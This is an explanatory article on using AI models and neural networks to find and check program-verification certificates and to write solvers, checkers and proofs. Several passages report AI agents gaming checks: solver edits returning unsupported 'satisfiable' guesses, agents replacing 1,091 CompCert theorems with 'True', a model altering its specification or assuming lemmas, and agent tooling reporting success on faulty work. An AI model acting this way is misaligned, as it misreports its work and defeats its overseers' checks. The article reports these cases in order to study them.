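RAINFALL proved 302 of the 358 programs at the first attempt and 31 more after feedback. Part of that gain came just from trying again. On the collection of 170, the first attempt solved 145. The total rose to 155 when the feedback was only that the answer was wrong, and to 161 when it also included the reason.

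Li and colleagues tested a simpler design in which the model only names a ranking function and the tool writes the assertions. This leaves the model little opportunity to alter the program or omit a condition. The simpler design proved 326 programs, almost as many as the full version. After the first attempt it was ahead, with 312 programs proved against 302.

Three of the models performed almost equally well on the 170 programs, but their costs differed widely. GPT-5.5 proved 163 at an average of 9 cents per program, DeepSeek 161 at 1.5 cents, and Claude Opus 4.7 160 at 29 cents. Qwen-Plus proved only 138.

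LIFT, another system from 2026, avoids ranking functions on the expectation that they are too difficult for language models, because a small mistake makes one invalid. Its model instead proposes an upper limit on the number of passes, which can be higher than necessary and still prove termination. With the same DeepSeek model, LIFT proved termination for 140 of the 170 programs, so the concern about ranking functions seems exaggerated, at least for short programs.

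RAINFALL handles only programs with a single `while` loop. Li and colleagues leave nested loops and sequences of loops to future work. They also assume that integers never overflow, as much earlier work on ranking functions does, so a separate tool has to establish that no overflow occurs.

### Circuits that should never stop

A circuit normally runs for as long as it has power, so engineers want to prove that it keeps making progress, not that it terminates. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a controller that repeatedly fills a buffer with seven packets and then empties it. The property to prove is that the buffer will always become full again and always become empty again.

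This property fails if, from some moment on, the buffer is never full. To rule that out, the method runs a small machine, called an automaton, alongside the circuit. At any moment the automaton may enter a marked state, which stands for "the buffer will never be full again", but it can stay there only while the buffer isn't full. If no run can stay in the marked state forever, the buffer must keep becoming full.

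A ranking function can prove this if it falls on every step the automaton takes from a marked state and never rises on any other step. In the example, the value is 8 when the buffer is empty, 7 when it holds one packet, and 1 when it is full. When the controller starts emptying the buffer, the value jumps to 14. This jump doesn't invalidate the proof, because the automaton has no step from the marked state while the buffer is full. Another function covers the case where the buffer is never empty again.

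The researchers trained networks with hidden layers of 8 and 5 units on random runs, much as νTerm does. They converted all the weights to whole numbers before the check. The converted network is the certificate, so the solver uses the exact arithmetic that defines it, and the rounding errors that affect other verifiers cannot occur.

They tested the method on 194 tasks, allowing five hours for each. It completed 180, compared with 117 for nuXmv and 57 for ABC, both leading academic tools, and 156 for an unnamed commercial tool. But the tasks come from only ten designs at different sizes, so the results are better evidence of how well the method handles larger versions of a circuit than of how well it handles new kinds. On the tasks from a serial transmitter, a simple design, the other three tools needed less than a second, while the network took minutes. On a video controller, training got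 stuck every time and the method solved none of the ten tasks.

*Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2025) replaced gradient descent with a constraint solver. The solver treats the network's weights as unknown integers and looks for values that satisfy every condition at each counterexample on a list, which starts empty. The network starts as a weighted sum, and the method adds a hidden unit whenever no weights fit. When weights do fit, the checker either accepts the network or adds new counterexamples to the list.

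The new network, together with a learned limit κ, also serves as an invariant. Its output must be at most κ on every starting state. From any state where the output is at most κ, a program step must not raise the output, and must lower it if that state is marked. The output therefore never exceeds κ on a real run, so the proof can ignore every state with an output above κ. The cubed loop needed a similar way to exclude states like x = −2 if the program never reaches them.

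For example, suppose a counter starts at 0 and rises by 1 at each step. Signal a is on while the counter is below 60, and signal b is on when it equals 60. We want to prove that a stays on until b comes on. The network's output can start at 61 and fall by 1 at each step, reaching 1 when the counter is 60. Neither signal is on when the counter is 61, so a run that got there before b had come on would violate the property. The network can give that state an output above κ, and the conditions then guarantee that no run reaches it.

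The benchmark now had 634 tasks from eleven designs:

| What the task asks for | Tasks | New method | nuXmv | rIC3 | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something bad never happens | 206 | 190 | 206 | 196 | 206 |
| Something good eventually happens | 219 | 192 | 180 | 110 | 78 |
| Both | 209 | 172 | 154 | 129 | 96 |

Conventional tools remain better at tasks that need only an invariant, for which they have been tuned for decades. Networks do better when a proof needs a ranking function. Hidden units helped a good deal with this, since weighted sums alone completed only 48 percent of all the tasks, compared with 87 percent for the full method.

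Gradient descent gave inconsistent results. The 2024 method had originally solved none of the 10 video controller tasks and all 14 tasks from another design. When the researchers reran it for comparison, it solved 9 of the 10 and only 3 of the 14. The constraint solver sometimes crashed, found no weights within the allowed range, or returned weights that did not reproduce the results it had calculated. Using Z3 to find the weights raised the share of completed tasks from 87 to 96 percent, but Z3 took about seven times as long.

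### Programs that flip coins

If a program uses random numbers, an assertion may fail with some small probability. Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks*, train networks to put an upper limit on that probability. The network computes a value V from the program's state. V must never be negative, it must be at least 1 wherever the assertion fails, and everywhere else its average after the next step must be no higher than its present value. Mathematicians call such a function a *supermartingale*.

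The starting value of V is then an upper bound on the probability of failure, because the average of V over all runs never rises above it. If a share p of the runs fails, those runs alone contribute at least p to the average, so p cannot exceed the starting value.

In one of their programs, x starts at 10. Each pass flips a fair coin and either subtracts 2 from x or adds 1. The loop stops when x is negative, and the assertion fails if x ever exceeds 100. A single ReLU unit gives a valid certificate:

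V = max(x + 1, 0) / 102

V equals 1 at x = 101. At x = 0, V is 1/102, and the next value of x is −2 or 1, where V is 0 or 2/102, so the average stays at 1/102. For larger x, the average next value of V is lower than the current one. V starts at 11/102, which proves that the assertion fails with a probability of at most 10.8 percent. A conventional method that looks for weighted sums proved a bound of 9.9 percent, and a trained network with three units proved 2.7 percent.

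All these bounds are correct but very loose. The function V = φ^(x − 101), where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618, gives a much tighter one. A pass multiplies V by either 1/φ², about 0.382, or φ, and these two factors average exactly 1, so V meets all three conditions. At x = 10, V is about 10^−19. Soundness guarantees that the real risk is no greater than the bound, but a user who saw only the 2.7 percent bound might reject a program that practically never fails.

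Abate and colleagues tested 17 programs. On four, the networks found bounds where the conventional method found none. On six others, the networks' bounds were clearly tighter. For a robot moving along the edge of a cliff, for example, the bound on the probability of a fall dropped from 45 percent to about 6 percent. On the seven simplest programs, the conventional bounds were slightly tighter. The conventional method also took less than half a second per program, while the networks took between six seconds and four minutes.

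### How large a certificate can the checker handle?

The networks in all these systems are tiny by machine learning standards, mainly because the solver has to account for every possible input. Giacobbe and colleagues tried νTerm on loops with up to ten conditions joined by "or", each of which needs its own hidden unit. Training still worked well, but checking began to be the bottleneck. In the 2024 hardware experiments, training was faster than checking on 97 percent of the tasks, and at least ten times faster on 46 percent.

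The checker also affects which functions the learner can use. νTerm uses ReLU units because solvers can handle them efficiently. An earlier system used smooth S-shaped units in its ranking functions. These lack efficient and complete checking methods, so its developers had to write special methods to check them.

Language models have a similar problem, even though their ranking functions are short. RAINFALL with DeepSeek failed on nine of the 170 programs in the smaller collection. For three of these, the model had found a valid ranking function, but UAutomizer couldn't confirm it within the 60-second limit. UAutomizer did confirm them when Li and colleagues allowed ten minutes.

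A better generator can reduce the checker's work as well as add to it. On three more of the nine programs, DeepSeek proposed ranking functions that treated large ranges of integers case by case, and UAutomizer could not confirm them within ten minutes. For the same three programs, GPT-5.5 found ranking functions that UAutomizer confirmed in less than a minute.

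## Can AI write the verification algorithm, and what vouches for it?

A model can also write the verification algorithm itself, as rules or code that then run without the model. People can read such code, test it and sometimes prove it correct. How far they can trust its verdicts depends on the evidence for them. Tests cover only the programs somebody tried, a certificate covers a single run, and a proof that the algorithm is correct covers every program it will analyse.

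### When is a rule sound?

In abstract interpretation, the verifier needs a rule for each operation that turns a description of the possible states, such as a range for a variable, into a description of the states afterwards. Such a rule is an *abstract transformer*. Gomber, Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation*, state the standard condition for soundness. For every description a,

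op(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(op#(a)).

Here γ(a) is the set of states that fit the description a, op is the real operation, and op# is the rule. If we apply the real operation to any state that fits a, the result must fit the description that the rule produces from a.

Take the statement `y = x * x`, and suppose x lies between l and u. Here are three candidate rules for the range of y:

| Rule | x from 1 to 3 | x from −2 to 3 | Sound? |
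|---|---|---|---|
| From l² to u² | 1 to 9 | 4 to 9 | No |
| From the smallest to the largest of l², lu and u² | 1 to 9 | −6 to 9 | Yes |
| As above, but using only l² and u², and starting at 0 if x can be 0 | 1 to 9 | 0 to 9 | Yes |

The rule "from l² to u²" is unsound because x = 0 gives y = 0, which is not between 4 and 9. It would still pass every test on positive ranges. The rule that uses lu is sound but imprecise, since a square is never negative. The last rule gives the smallest range that covers every result.

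The proof that the last rule is sound has three cases. If x is never negative, squaring preserves order, so y lies between l² and u². If x is never positive, squaring reverses order, so y lies between u² and l². If x can be 0, y is at least 0 and at most the larger of l² and u², because no square is negative and the largest square is at one end of the range. These three cases cover infinitely many ranges. The whole analysis is sound if there is such a proof for every rule in the verifier and for the steps that merge descriptions and handle loops.

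### Rules learned from recorded runs

In *Learning a Static Analyzer from Data* (2016), Bielik, Raychev and Vechev learned rules for JavaScript without proofs of this kind. One of their analyses determines which objects each variable may refer to. They ran many programs to record what the variables referred to, then trained a decision tree that reproduced these results from the code around each variable.

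This two-line program shows how such a tree can go wrong:

```
var b = {};
a = b;
```

The correct rule is that `a` may refer to whatever the right-hand side of the assignment refers to. But a rule that uses the variable declared in the preceding statement also gives the correct answer here. Another component therefore changes the training programs to look for one that the current rules get wrong. If it inserts `var c = 1` between the lines, the second rule gives the wrong answer, that `a` refers to 1. The changed program joins the training data, and the learner runs again.

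The usual remedy for overfitting is to prefer simpler rules. Bielik and colleagues rejected this because an analyser has to handle a language's corner cases, which simple rules tend to miss. Their system found useful rules that were missing from hand-made analysers, including Facebook's Flow.

Bielik and colleagues defined correctness relative to a set of programs and test inputs, so the rules must cover everything those programs did on those inputs. When the learner can't match the recorded results exactly, it gives a broader answer, which keeps the analyser sound on the dataset. They state that this does not guarantee soundness for all JavaScript programs. They knew of no tool that could prove an analyser correct automatically, and running one on the thousands of candidates the learner discards would have been too slow anyway.

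### Solvers that have to justify each answer

If a solver supplies a certificate with every answer, its own code doesn't have to be correct. A SAT solver can justify "satisfiable" with an assignment that makes the formula true. For "unsatisfiable", it can write a proof, which is a list of new clauses that each follow from earlier ones by a simple check. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example with four clauses:

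1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The proof starts by adding the clause "x". This step can be checked by assuming that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true and clause 2 fails, so x must be true. The proof ends with a contradiction, because once x is true, clause 3 forces y to be true and clause 4 fails. NeuroSAT's "unsatisfiable" answers came with no such proof.

Certificates let a language model rewrite a solver without anyone having to trust the new code. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, did this with entire SAT solvers, each with tens of thousands of lines of code. Their system, SATLUTION, started from five solvers in the 2024 SAT Competition and ran 70 cycles of the following loop:

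1. A Claude model studies the earlier results and plans a change.
2. Another Claude model edits the code.
3. The new version has to compile and solve 115 easy formulas without crashing or giving a wrong answer.
4. On a larger set of formulas, separate programs check every assignment and every proof. A single failure rejects the version.
5. A version that passes runs on 400 competition formulas, and the results guide the next plan.

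The best version solved 347 formulas from the 2025 competition, which SATLUTION had not used during development. The competition's winner solved 334 on the same machines. During development, four versions gave wrong answers or invalid proofs, and the checks removed them.

The models also worked under written rules, such as a ban on guessing answers. In an early trial without these rules, 7 of 20 cycles failed and 8 made the solver much worse. Some edits added shortcuts that stopped the search early and returned an unsupported guess of "satisfiable". For the first 33 cycles, Yu and colleagues withheld the official competition score from the models to discourage optimisations aimed only at that score.

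*IC3-Evolve* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar loop to IC3, an algorithm that checks whether a circuit can reach a bad state. IC3's certificate for "unsafe" is a run that a simulator can replay. Its certificate for "safe" is an invariant, which has to meet the same three conditions as a loop invariant. In each of 200 rounds, GPT-5-Codex proposed a small patch to selected parts of the code. If the patched program solved a problem without producing a valid certificate, the system rejected the patch, however fast the program was.

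Most accepted patches change how the program spends its time. IC3 learns facts about the states a circuit can reach within a certain number of steps, then tries to extend each fact to one more step. One patch skipped groups of facts that had repeatedly failed to extend, and timeouts on the 100 development problems fell from 25 to 22. Another patch would have solved nine more problems, but its certificates failed the check, without which the system would have adopted it.

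| Program | Development problems solved, of 100 | New public problems solved, of 100 | Industrial problems solved, of 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC3ref, the starting point | 75 | 75 | 187 |
| IC3ref with the SAT solver CaDiCaL | 85 | 85 | 198 |
| rIC3 with CaDiCaL | 86 | 89 | 182 |
| IC3-Evolve | 92 | 94 | 225 |

IC3-Evolve also uses CaDiCaL, so the second row is a fairer baseline than the first. Against it, the patches added 7 to 9 solved problems on the public sets and 27 on the industrial set. The industrial gain came entirely from proofs of safety, which rose from 160 to 189, while the number of circuits found unsafe fell from 38 to 36.

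In both projects, the checks during development cover only the problems that the program ran on, so a bug that appears only on other problems can survive. Miao and colleagues' 100 development problems are a small sample for ruling out such bugs. But the finished programs can produce certificates, so users don't have to rely on tests. If they check a certificate for every answer and treat a failed check as "unknown", such a bug can't lead them to accept a false result.

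Janota and Olšák (2026) found in *LLM2SMT* that certificates can also be the hardest part for a model to write. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 build an SMT solver without any human-written code. The solver handles equations between functions about which it knows only that equal inputs give equal outputs. A person gave instructions and pointed out some of the failures. The model wrote a random formula generator, compared its solver's answers with an existing solver's, and fixed the differences. One early bug let the solver treat "true" and "false" as equal, so it declared some satisfiable formulas unsatisfiable, a mistake that can make a faulty program look correct in verification.

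The finished solver answered 7,468 benchmark problems, compared with 7,500 for Z3. Janota and Olšák also asked the model to make the solver write a proof of each "unsatisfiable" answer for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Lean certified only 285 of about 4,170 such answers. On 2,244 others, one of Lean's automatic proof methods failed, and most of the rest ran out of time. The model struggled to work out which of the solver's steps a proof had to include, and Lean is not well suited to formulas as large as these.

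These failures don't show that the answers were wrong, and Janota and Olšák found no erroneous proofs. But the solver reports its answer whether or not a proof exists, so about 93 percent of its "unsatisfiable" answers are supported only by testing. IC3-Evolve's development loop, by contrast, rejects a patch when a certificate is missing.

### Rules proved for every input

Once a rule is proved sound, the verifier can use it without a certificate for each run. Wang, Sung and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Provably Sound Side Channel Analyses*, learned such rules for cryptographic software. A chip's power use can reveal the values it handles, so programmers hide a secret bit, key, by storing r ⊕ key instead, where r is a random bit and ⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 otherwise. The stored bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the key is, so it reveals nothing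 about the key.

A later step can undo this protection. The values r ⊕ key and r ⊕ b both look random, but combining them with ⊕ cancels r and leaves key ⊕ b, which depends on the key. The rule "the result is random if one operand is random" is therefore unsound, even though it gives the right answer for many programs.

Wang, Sung and colleagues' system, GPS, learns a decision tree from programs in which people labelled each variable. For each rule in the tree, a prover tries to derive the same conclusion from established rules the researchers collected from published papers. If the prover fails, it returns the pattern to the learner as a counterexample. The learner can also create new features, and in the paper's main example it added one that detects when a random input appears in both operands. The resulting rule classifies a value as random if its right operand is random and this feature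 is absent. GPS needed 11 rounds and 27 counterexamples to reach a set of rules it could prove.

Bad labels can make the learned analyser less precise but not unsound, because GPS adds only proved rules and otherwise treats a variable as potentially leaking. An error in the established rules could still make it unsound. On 568 C programs, GPS matched the accuracy of two hand-made tools and was on average 300 times faster than one and 900 times faster than the other. Running the established rules directly might be too slow or never finish, so learning turned them into an analyser fast enough to use.

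Language models can propose more complicated rules. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, they wrote rules for verifiers of neural networks, including one for HardSigmoid, a function that is 0 for inputs below −3, 1 for inputs above 3, and linear in between. The researchers chose HardSigmoid because nobody had published a sound rule for it in the kind of description they used, so the model could not have memorised one.

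Each description includes a lower and an upper straight line for the output. Suppose a model proposes (x + 3)/6 as the upper line for every range of inputs. This line works for x ≥ −3, but at x = −9 it gives −1, which is below the true value of 0. A tool based on Z3 checks each candidate for all possible ranges, not just a sample, and returns a counterexample if the rule fails. The system also measures how badly each candidate violates the soundness condition and starts the next round from the one with the smallest violation. If no candidate passes within the allowed attempts, the system adopts no rule.

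The researchers expect ordinary programs to be harder because their variables often have no upper or lower limit, while the inputs to a network verifier usually have both.

People can add proved rules to an existing analyser without replacing the old ones. *Nice to Meet You* (2025) compares automatically constructed rules with those in LLVM, a widely used compiler framework whose developers have refined its rules over years. For some operations, using both rules gives a more precise result than using LLVM's alone. Combining them is safe only if both are sound. In that case, if one rule gives the range 0 to 9 and the other gives 4 to 20, the value must lie in both ranges, so it is between 4 and 9.

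Gomber and colleagues avoid unsound candidates by writing a general formula with adjustable parameters. As with the dual variables for neural networks, every permitted setting gives a sound result. In one of their examples, the analyser has established that x ≤ 10, y ≥ 1 and x − y ≤ −1, and the program then sets x to x − y. A standard library uses only the separate limits on x and y, which give an upper bound of 9 for the new x. The third fact gives an upper bound of −1. The analysis uses gradient steps to search for parameters that give tighter results like this one, and it can stop at any time. It reached the most precise invariants up to 3.2 times faster than existing methods.

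### A borrow checker with a machine-written proof

Proofs about a complete analysis are much longer than proofs about single rules, and AI has recently begun to write them. One example from November 2026 concerns the programming language Rust, whose compiler rejects programs that might use memory after releasing it. Here is such a program:

```
let mut v = Box::new(1);
let r = &mut *v;
v = Box::new(2);
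println!("{}", *r);
```

The reference r points to the memory that holds 1. The third line releases that memory, and the last line tries to read it. The compiler's *borrow checker* detects this.

*Verified Implementation of the Next-gen Borrow Checking Algorithm for Rust* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2026) implements a version of Polonius, Rust's planned new borrow checker, as an abstract interpretation. For each reference, it tracks the places the reference may have borrowed from. If a function takes references to x and y and returns one of them depending on a condition, the result borrows from only one on any given run, but the analysis lists both. If the program then releases y while the result is still in use, the checker rejects the program, even if the result always borrows from x.

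Wu and colleagues wrote the analysis, the formal model of Rust and the statements of the theorems. They also wrote a proof of about 100 pages on paper and used AI tools to spell out its individual steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then converted this into formal proofs for Rocq, another program that checks proofs:

| Part | Lines of Rocq code | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| The borrow checker | 4,369 | People |
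| The formal model of how programs run | 1,454 | People |
| The proofs | 60,937 | GPT-6 Astra |

The AI wrote over 90 percent of the code, but it did not design the analysis, choose what to prove or find the main argument. Its part took about two weeks. Wu and colleagues report that this went fairly smoothly because they had already solved most of the conceptual problems on paper.

The main theorem states that an accepted program never uses a reference to released memory. The proof first shows that the sets of places still include the actual places after every step of a run, which is another form of the soundness condition for abstract transformers. It then shows that accepted programs use references to the same memory in a strict nested order, and that a program that follows this order can't reach released memory through a reference.

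The theorem applies to a subset of Rust that excludes closures, traits and unsafe code, and it assumes that the compiler's other safety checks have already passed. It covers the new implementation, not the code in the Rust compiler. The two implementations gave the same verdict on 499 of 510 test programs. The new checker accepted seven programs that the compiler's version rejected, mostly because the compiler has stricter requirements for function signatures. The theorem covers those seven programs too, so they are not evidence of unsoundness.

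Other projects suggest that models need less and less help with the proofs themselves. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6, with human guidance, wrote about 6,000 lines of proof in about 96 hours to show that a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 proved every lemma it was given without an expert's help, including all 318 in one library, of which earlier systems had proved barely one in eight.

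### Has AI written both an algorithm and its soundness proof?

AI has written verification algorithms for solvers and proof checkers. In Philipp's project, agents running mostly on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote checkers for three kinds of solver, including SAT and SMT solvers, along with proofs that the checkers are sound. Philipp decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but no person reviewed the code or the proofs.

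For most formats, the agents built two checkers. They wrote a specification, a checker and a soundness proof in Isabelle, a proof-checking program. Then they wrote a faster checker in Rust and verified it with Verus, a Rust verifier. They proved that if the fast SAT checker accepts, the input file contains a formula that no assignment satisfies. The proof covers every possible input file, including files made to deceive the checker. On large proofs the checker was as fast as a leading unverified one, and with eight processor threads it took 38 percent of the time.

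One part of the project is a solver as well as a checker. It takes a formula about fixed-width binary numbers, translates it into a SAT problem, runs CaDiCaL on it and checks the resulting proof. A single theorem covers every step except the CaDiCaL run, which nobody has to trust.

Verus relies on Z3, so a bug in Z3 could have made a faulty checker look correct. Philipp therefore had the new checkers certify all 3,726 Z3 answers that Verus used on 20 sets of code, including the code of the checkers themselves. For 3,710 of the answers, both SMT checkers had to agree, and the proof of one of them depends on Isabelle, not Z3, which makes the test less circular.

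The agents' own tests missed some of their mistakes. Part of the project needed a formal description of the language Verus uses internally. Four of six independent reviews of this description found serious errors, although the agents' software had reported complete success each time. One reviewer wrote a false claim that the system reported as both validated and certified.

A smaller experiment had similar problems. In *Are we formal proofs yet?* (2026), Spiwack describes writing the specification of a tiny SAT solver and having a language model write nearly all the code and all the proofs. The model sometimes changed his specification or assumed a lemma instead of proving it. Once it copied the entire program to avoid proving that a revised version was correct. Spiwack estimates that writing the program himself without proofs would have been faster than using the model, but that writing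 both the program and the proofs by hand would have taken considerably longer.

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a theorem, but it doesn't check that the theorem is the intended one. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents translate CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, from Rocq to Lean. The first review, held before most of the proof work began, found that the agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with the word "True". Lean would have accepted proofs of these statements, but the proofs would have shown nothing about the compiler. The agents eventually proved all 4,908 items on the project's list.

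GPT-6 Astra then spent 24 hours improving the translated compiler, and had to keep the main theorem proved while it changed the code. Programs compiled with the improved version ran 11.7 percent faster than those compiled with the original CompCert, though part of this difference existed before the improvements. Here too, the AI wrote both new algorithms and their proofs, but for a compiler instead of a verifier.

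None of these projects produced a new analyser for a full programming language with both the analysis and the soundness proof written by AI, and nobody seems to have published one yet. The remaining gap looks fairly small. In the Rust project, people contributed the design and the paper proof, and models have become much better at programming and mathematics since late 2025.

Proving a small checker correct is often more practical than proving a large solver correct. Developers change solvers constantly, and each change can break a proof about the code. If the solver writes certificates, developers need to prove only the checker correct, and that proof remains valid when the solver changes. SATLUTION's solvers could use such a checker without modification, because the proofs they output can be converted to the format that Philipp's checker reads.

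### Why not prove a large network sound?

A soundness theorem for a learned verdict would state that whenever the network outputs "holds", the program has the property. For an analyser made of rules, the proof splits into one argument per rule. The analyser's description of the program's possible states covers the initial state, and each argument shows that applying the rule preserves this coverage when the program takes a step, so the description covers every later state too. The length of the proof depends on the number of rules, not on the number of programs.

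This works because each intermediate result is a statement about the program's state, such as "x is between 0 and 9". The statement is either true or false, so we can ask whether the next rule preserves its truth. A large network also computes in steps, but nobody knows which statements about the program its intermediate numbers correspond to, if any, so we can't prove step by step that the network preserves their truth.

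Existing network verifiers don't solve this problem, because they prove claims about simple regions of inputs, such as all images that differ slightly from a given one. The set of programs that can run forever is not such a region, and no procedure can list all its members. Even if programs are limited to 1,000 characters, an alphabet of 100 characters allows 10^2000 texts, too many to check one by one.

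The theorem is also probably false for current models, since even strong ones have accepted some faulty programs. No proof method can prove it for a network that makes such mistakes.

A small network with a narrow task can sometimes be made sound. Suppose a network learns the rule for `y = x * x` and, for x from −2 to 3, gives an upper limit of 8.98 instead of 9. This is unsound, but a network verifier could calculate the largest such error over a limited set of ranges, and the designer could widen every output by that amount. The method works because we can compare the network with an exact formula, which we don't have for verdicts about arbitrary programs.

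A verifier can use what a large network has learned and still be sound if the network writes that knowledge down in a form that people can prove correct. Bielik and colleagues made this argument for learned rules in 2016, when an expert would have had to verify the rules as a separate project. Language models can now write both the rules and much of the proof.

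## What must still be trusted when a checker has the last word?

In a generate-and-check system nobody has to trust the model, but users do have to trust everything between its proposal and the verdict. Suppose a model proposes "x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7" for the loop that starts at 3 and adds 7, and an SMT solver confirms the three conditions. Before we believe that the real program never sets x to 700, we still have to trust:

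- the solver
- the compiler, runtime and hardware that run the solver
- the tool that translated the loop into formulas, including any assumption that integers never overflow
- the specification, since "x is never 700" may not be what the programmer needed
- the script that runs the solver and reports its answer.

These parts make up the *trusted base*, and a mistake in any of them can turn a faulty program into a verified one.

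### Bugs in the checker

Bugs have led exact SAT solvers to give wrong answers often enough that the SAT Competition has required proofs for some of its results since 2013 (Ghanem, Schmitt and colleagues, 2024, *Learning Better Representations From Less Data For Propositional Satisfiability*). Checking such a proof can take longer than finding it.

Hand-written analysers have had similar problems. Kalita, Muduli and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing Abstract Transformers*, built Amurth, a tool that constructs rules for abstract interpretation. One of its tasks was to bound the absolute value of x, where x lies between l and r. The candidate "from 0 to r" works for x between 10 and 15, but for x between −5 and 3 it misses the value 5. Amurth searches for such counterexamples and adds them to its examples. It also checks precision, because otherwise it could return "any number", which is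 sound but useless. The final rule is "from the largest of 0, l and −r to the larger of −l and r". Kalita and colleagues compared Amurth's rules with the hand-written ones in two existing analysers and found that four of the hand-written rules were unsound.

Proof checkers such as Lean rely on a *kernel*, a fairly small program that inspects every finished proof. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that a particular loop terminates from every positive whole number x. The loop halves x if x is even, replaces it with 3x + 1 if x is odd, and stops at 1.

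*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), describes the missing check that the disproof exploited. When a definition nests one data type inside another, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. During this step, a parameter that the data never used could disappear before the kernel checked it. An ill-formed expression in that position was enough to derive a contradiction. Since a contradiction implies every statement, the same exploit could have "proved" that the Collatz loop always stops. Lean's developers posted a fix one hour after they received a short version of the exploit.

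This was one of several soundness bugs that people reported in Lean and Rocq between July and September 2026:

| System | What went wrong | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | The kernel allowed undefined variables inside some definitions | Patrick Hulin found it with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Lean | The kernel skipped a parameter of a nested type | An AI-assisted "disproof" used it |
| Lean | Answers to equality checks depended on which checks had come before | OpenAI's internal models found it |
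| Lean | The kernel skipped a safeguard when it could not work out a type | OpenAI's internal models found it |
| Lean | A 32-bit counter in the runtime overflowed | OpenAI's internal models found it |
| Lean | Compiled code disagreed with the logical definition of a function | The security firm Trail of Bits found it while using GPT-5.6 |
| Rocq | The termination check accepted an endless definition | Unknown |
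| Rocq | A check against paradoxes stayed off after a module had switched it off locally | Unknown |

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) lists the first bug, and its *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists the three that OpenAI's models found. Lean 4.34.0 also stopped supporting old versions of GMP, a library for large whole numbers, because bugs in them could make Lean accept false results.

The Rocq termination bug recorded in OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* is the most relevant to learned verifiers. Rocq has to reject recursive definitions that never terminate because they can make its logic inconsistent. If it accepted f(n) = f(n) + 1, then f(0) would equal its own successor, and 0 = 1 would follow. Rocq's hand-written check accepted a non-terminating definition that led to the same contradiction, which is the kind of soundness error people fear from a learned termination verifier.

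SMT solvers are much larger than proof kernels, and most of the systems described so far accept the solvers' answers without a certificate. Philipp's checkers certified some of Z3's answers, but users still have to trust Z3 for the rest.

### Code that the theorem does not cover

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes how a Claude agent tried to break it in April 2026. The agent received the code without the proofs and ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. In nearly 106 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code.

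Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs depend on, had a buffer overflow. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, and it computed that sum with 64-bit numbers, which wrap around to 0 at 2^64. A ZIP file of only 156 bytes can give the size of its contents as 2^64 − 1 bytes. For such a file, the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and could write past the end of them. The theorems about lean-zip remained true, but they assume that the runtime works correctly. A similar file crashed lean-zip by making it request more memory than the machine had. That fault was in the code that reads ZIP headers, which nobody had proved anything about.

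One of lean-zip's main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data under 1 gigabyte returns the original. This would also be true if both functions returned their input unchanged, so users also need the project's other proofs, which cover the compression format.

Some proofs add the compiler to the trusted base. Lean's `native_decide` command proves a statement by running compiled code and accepting the result. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploits a disagreement between the compiled code and Lean's logic. A one-byte slice taken at an enormous position in a string is empty in the logic, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Ordinary evaluation could therefore prove that the slice was empty, while `native_decide` could prove that it was not, and Fermat's Last Theorem followed from this contradiction in a few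 lines, even though the kernel worked as designed.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A valid proof of the wrong statement is little help, as when agents replaced CompCert theorems with "True". *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examined five sets of Lean problems used to test AI provers. Its software flagged 4,833 possible defects in about 10,000 problems and proved that 398 of them were real, such as false statements or contradictory assumptions. The count overstates the number of separate mistakes, because it includes several versions of the same problem sets, and half of the 398 were unproved axioms in one set.

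Many of the flagged problems involve Lean's conventions for arithmetic. Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately used the subtraction rule to write a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture. The real conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The misleading version requires only that the sum of the two primes minus the even number equal 0. The primes 3 and 3 satisfy this for 20, because 6 − 20 is 0 in Lean, and for every larger even number. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the submitted statement is true.

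Contradictory assumptions are another danger. One problem in the audit required that a repeating word have no shorter period, but its definition allowed a period of 0, which every word has. No word could meet the assumption, so any conclusion followed from it. Similarly, every program satisfies a software specification that covers only inputs with both n > 5 and n < 5.

No exact procedure can rule out such errors in general, because people state their intentions in ordinary language. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that resolving the ambiguities in written mathematics is harder than the halting problem. It also shows that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not match the written proof it accompanies. For program verification, such a mismatch matters less than a wrong specification, because any valid proof of the right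 statement is enough.

### Why a better proposer raises the stakes

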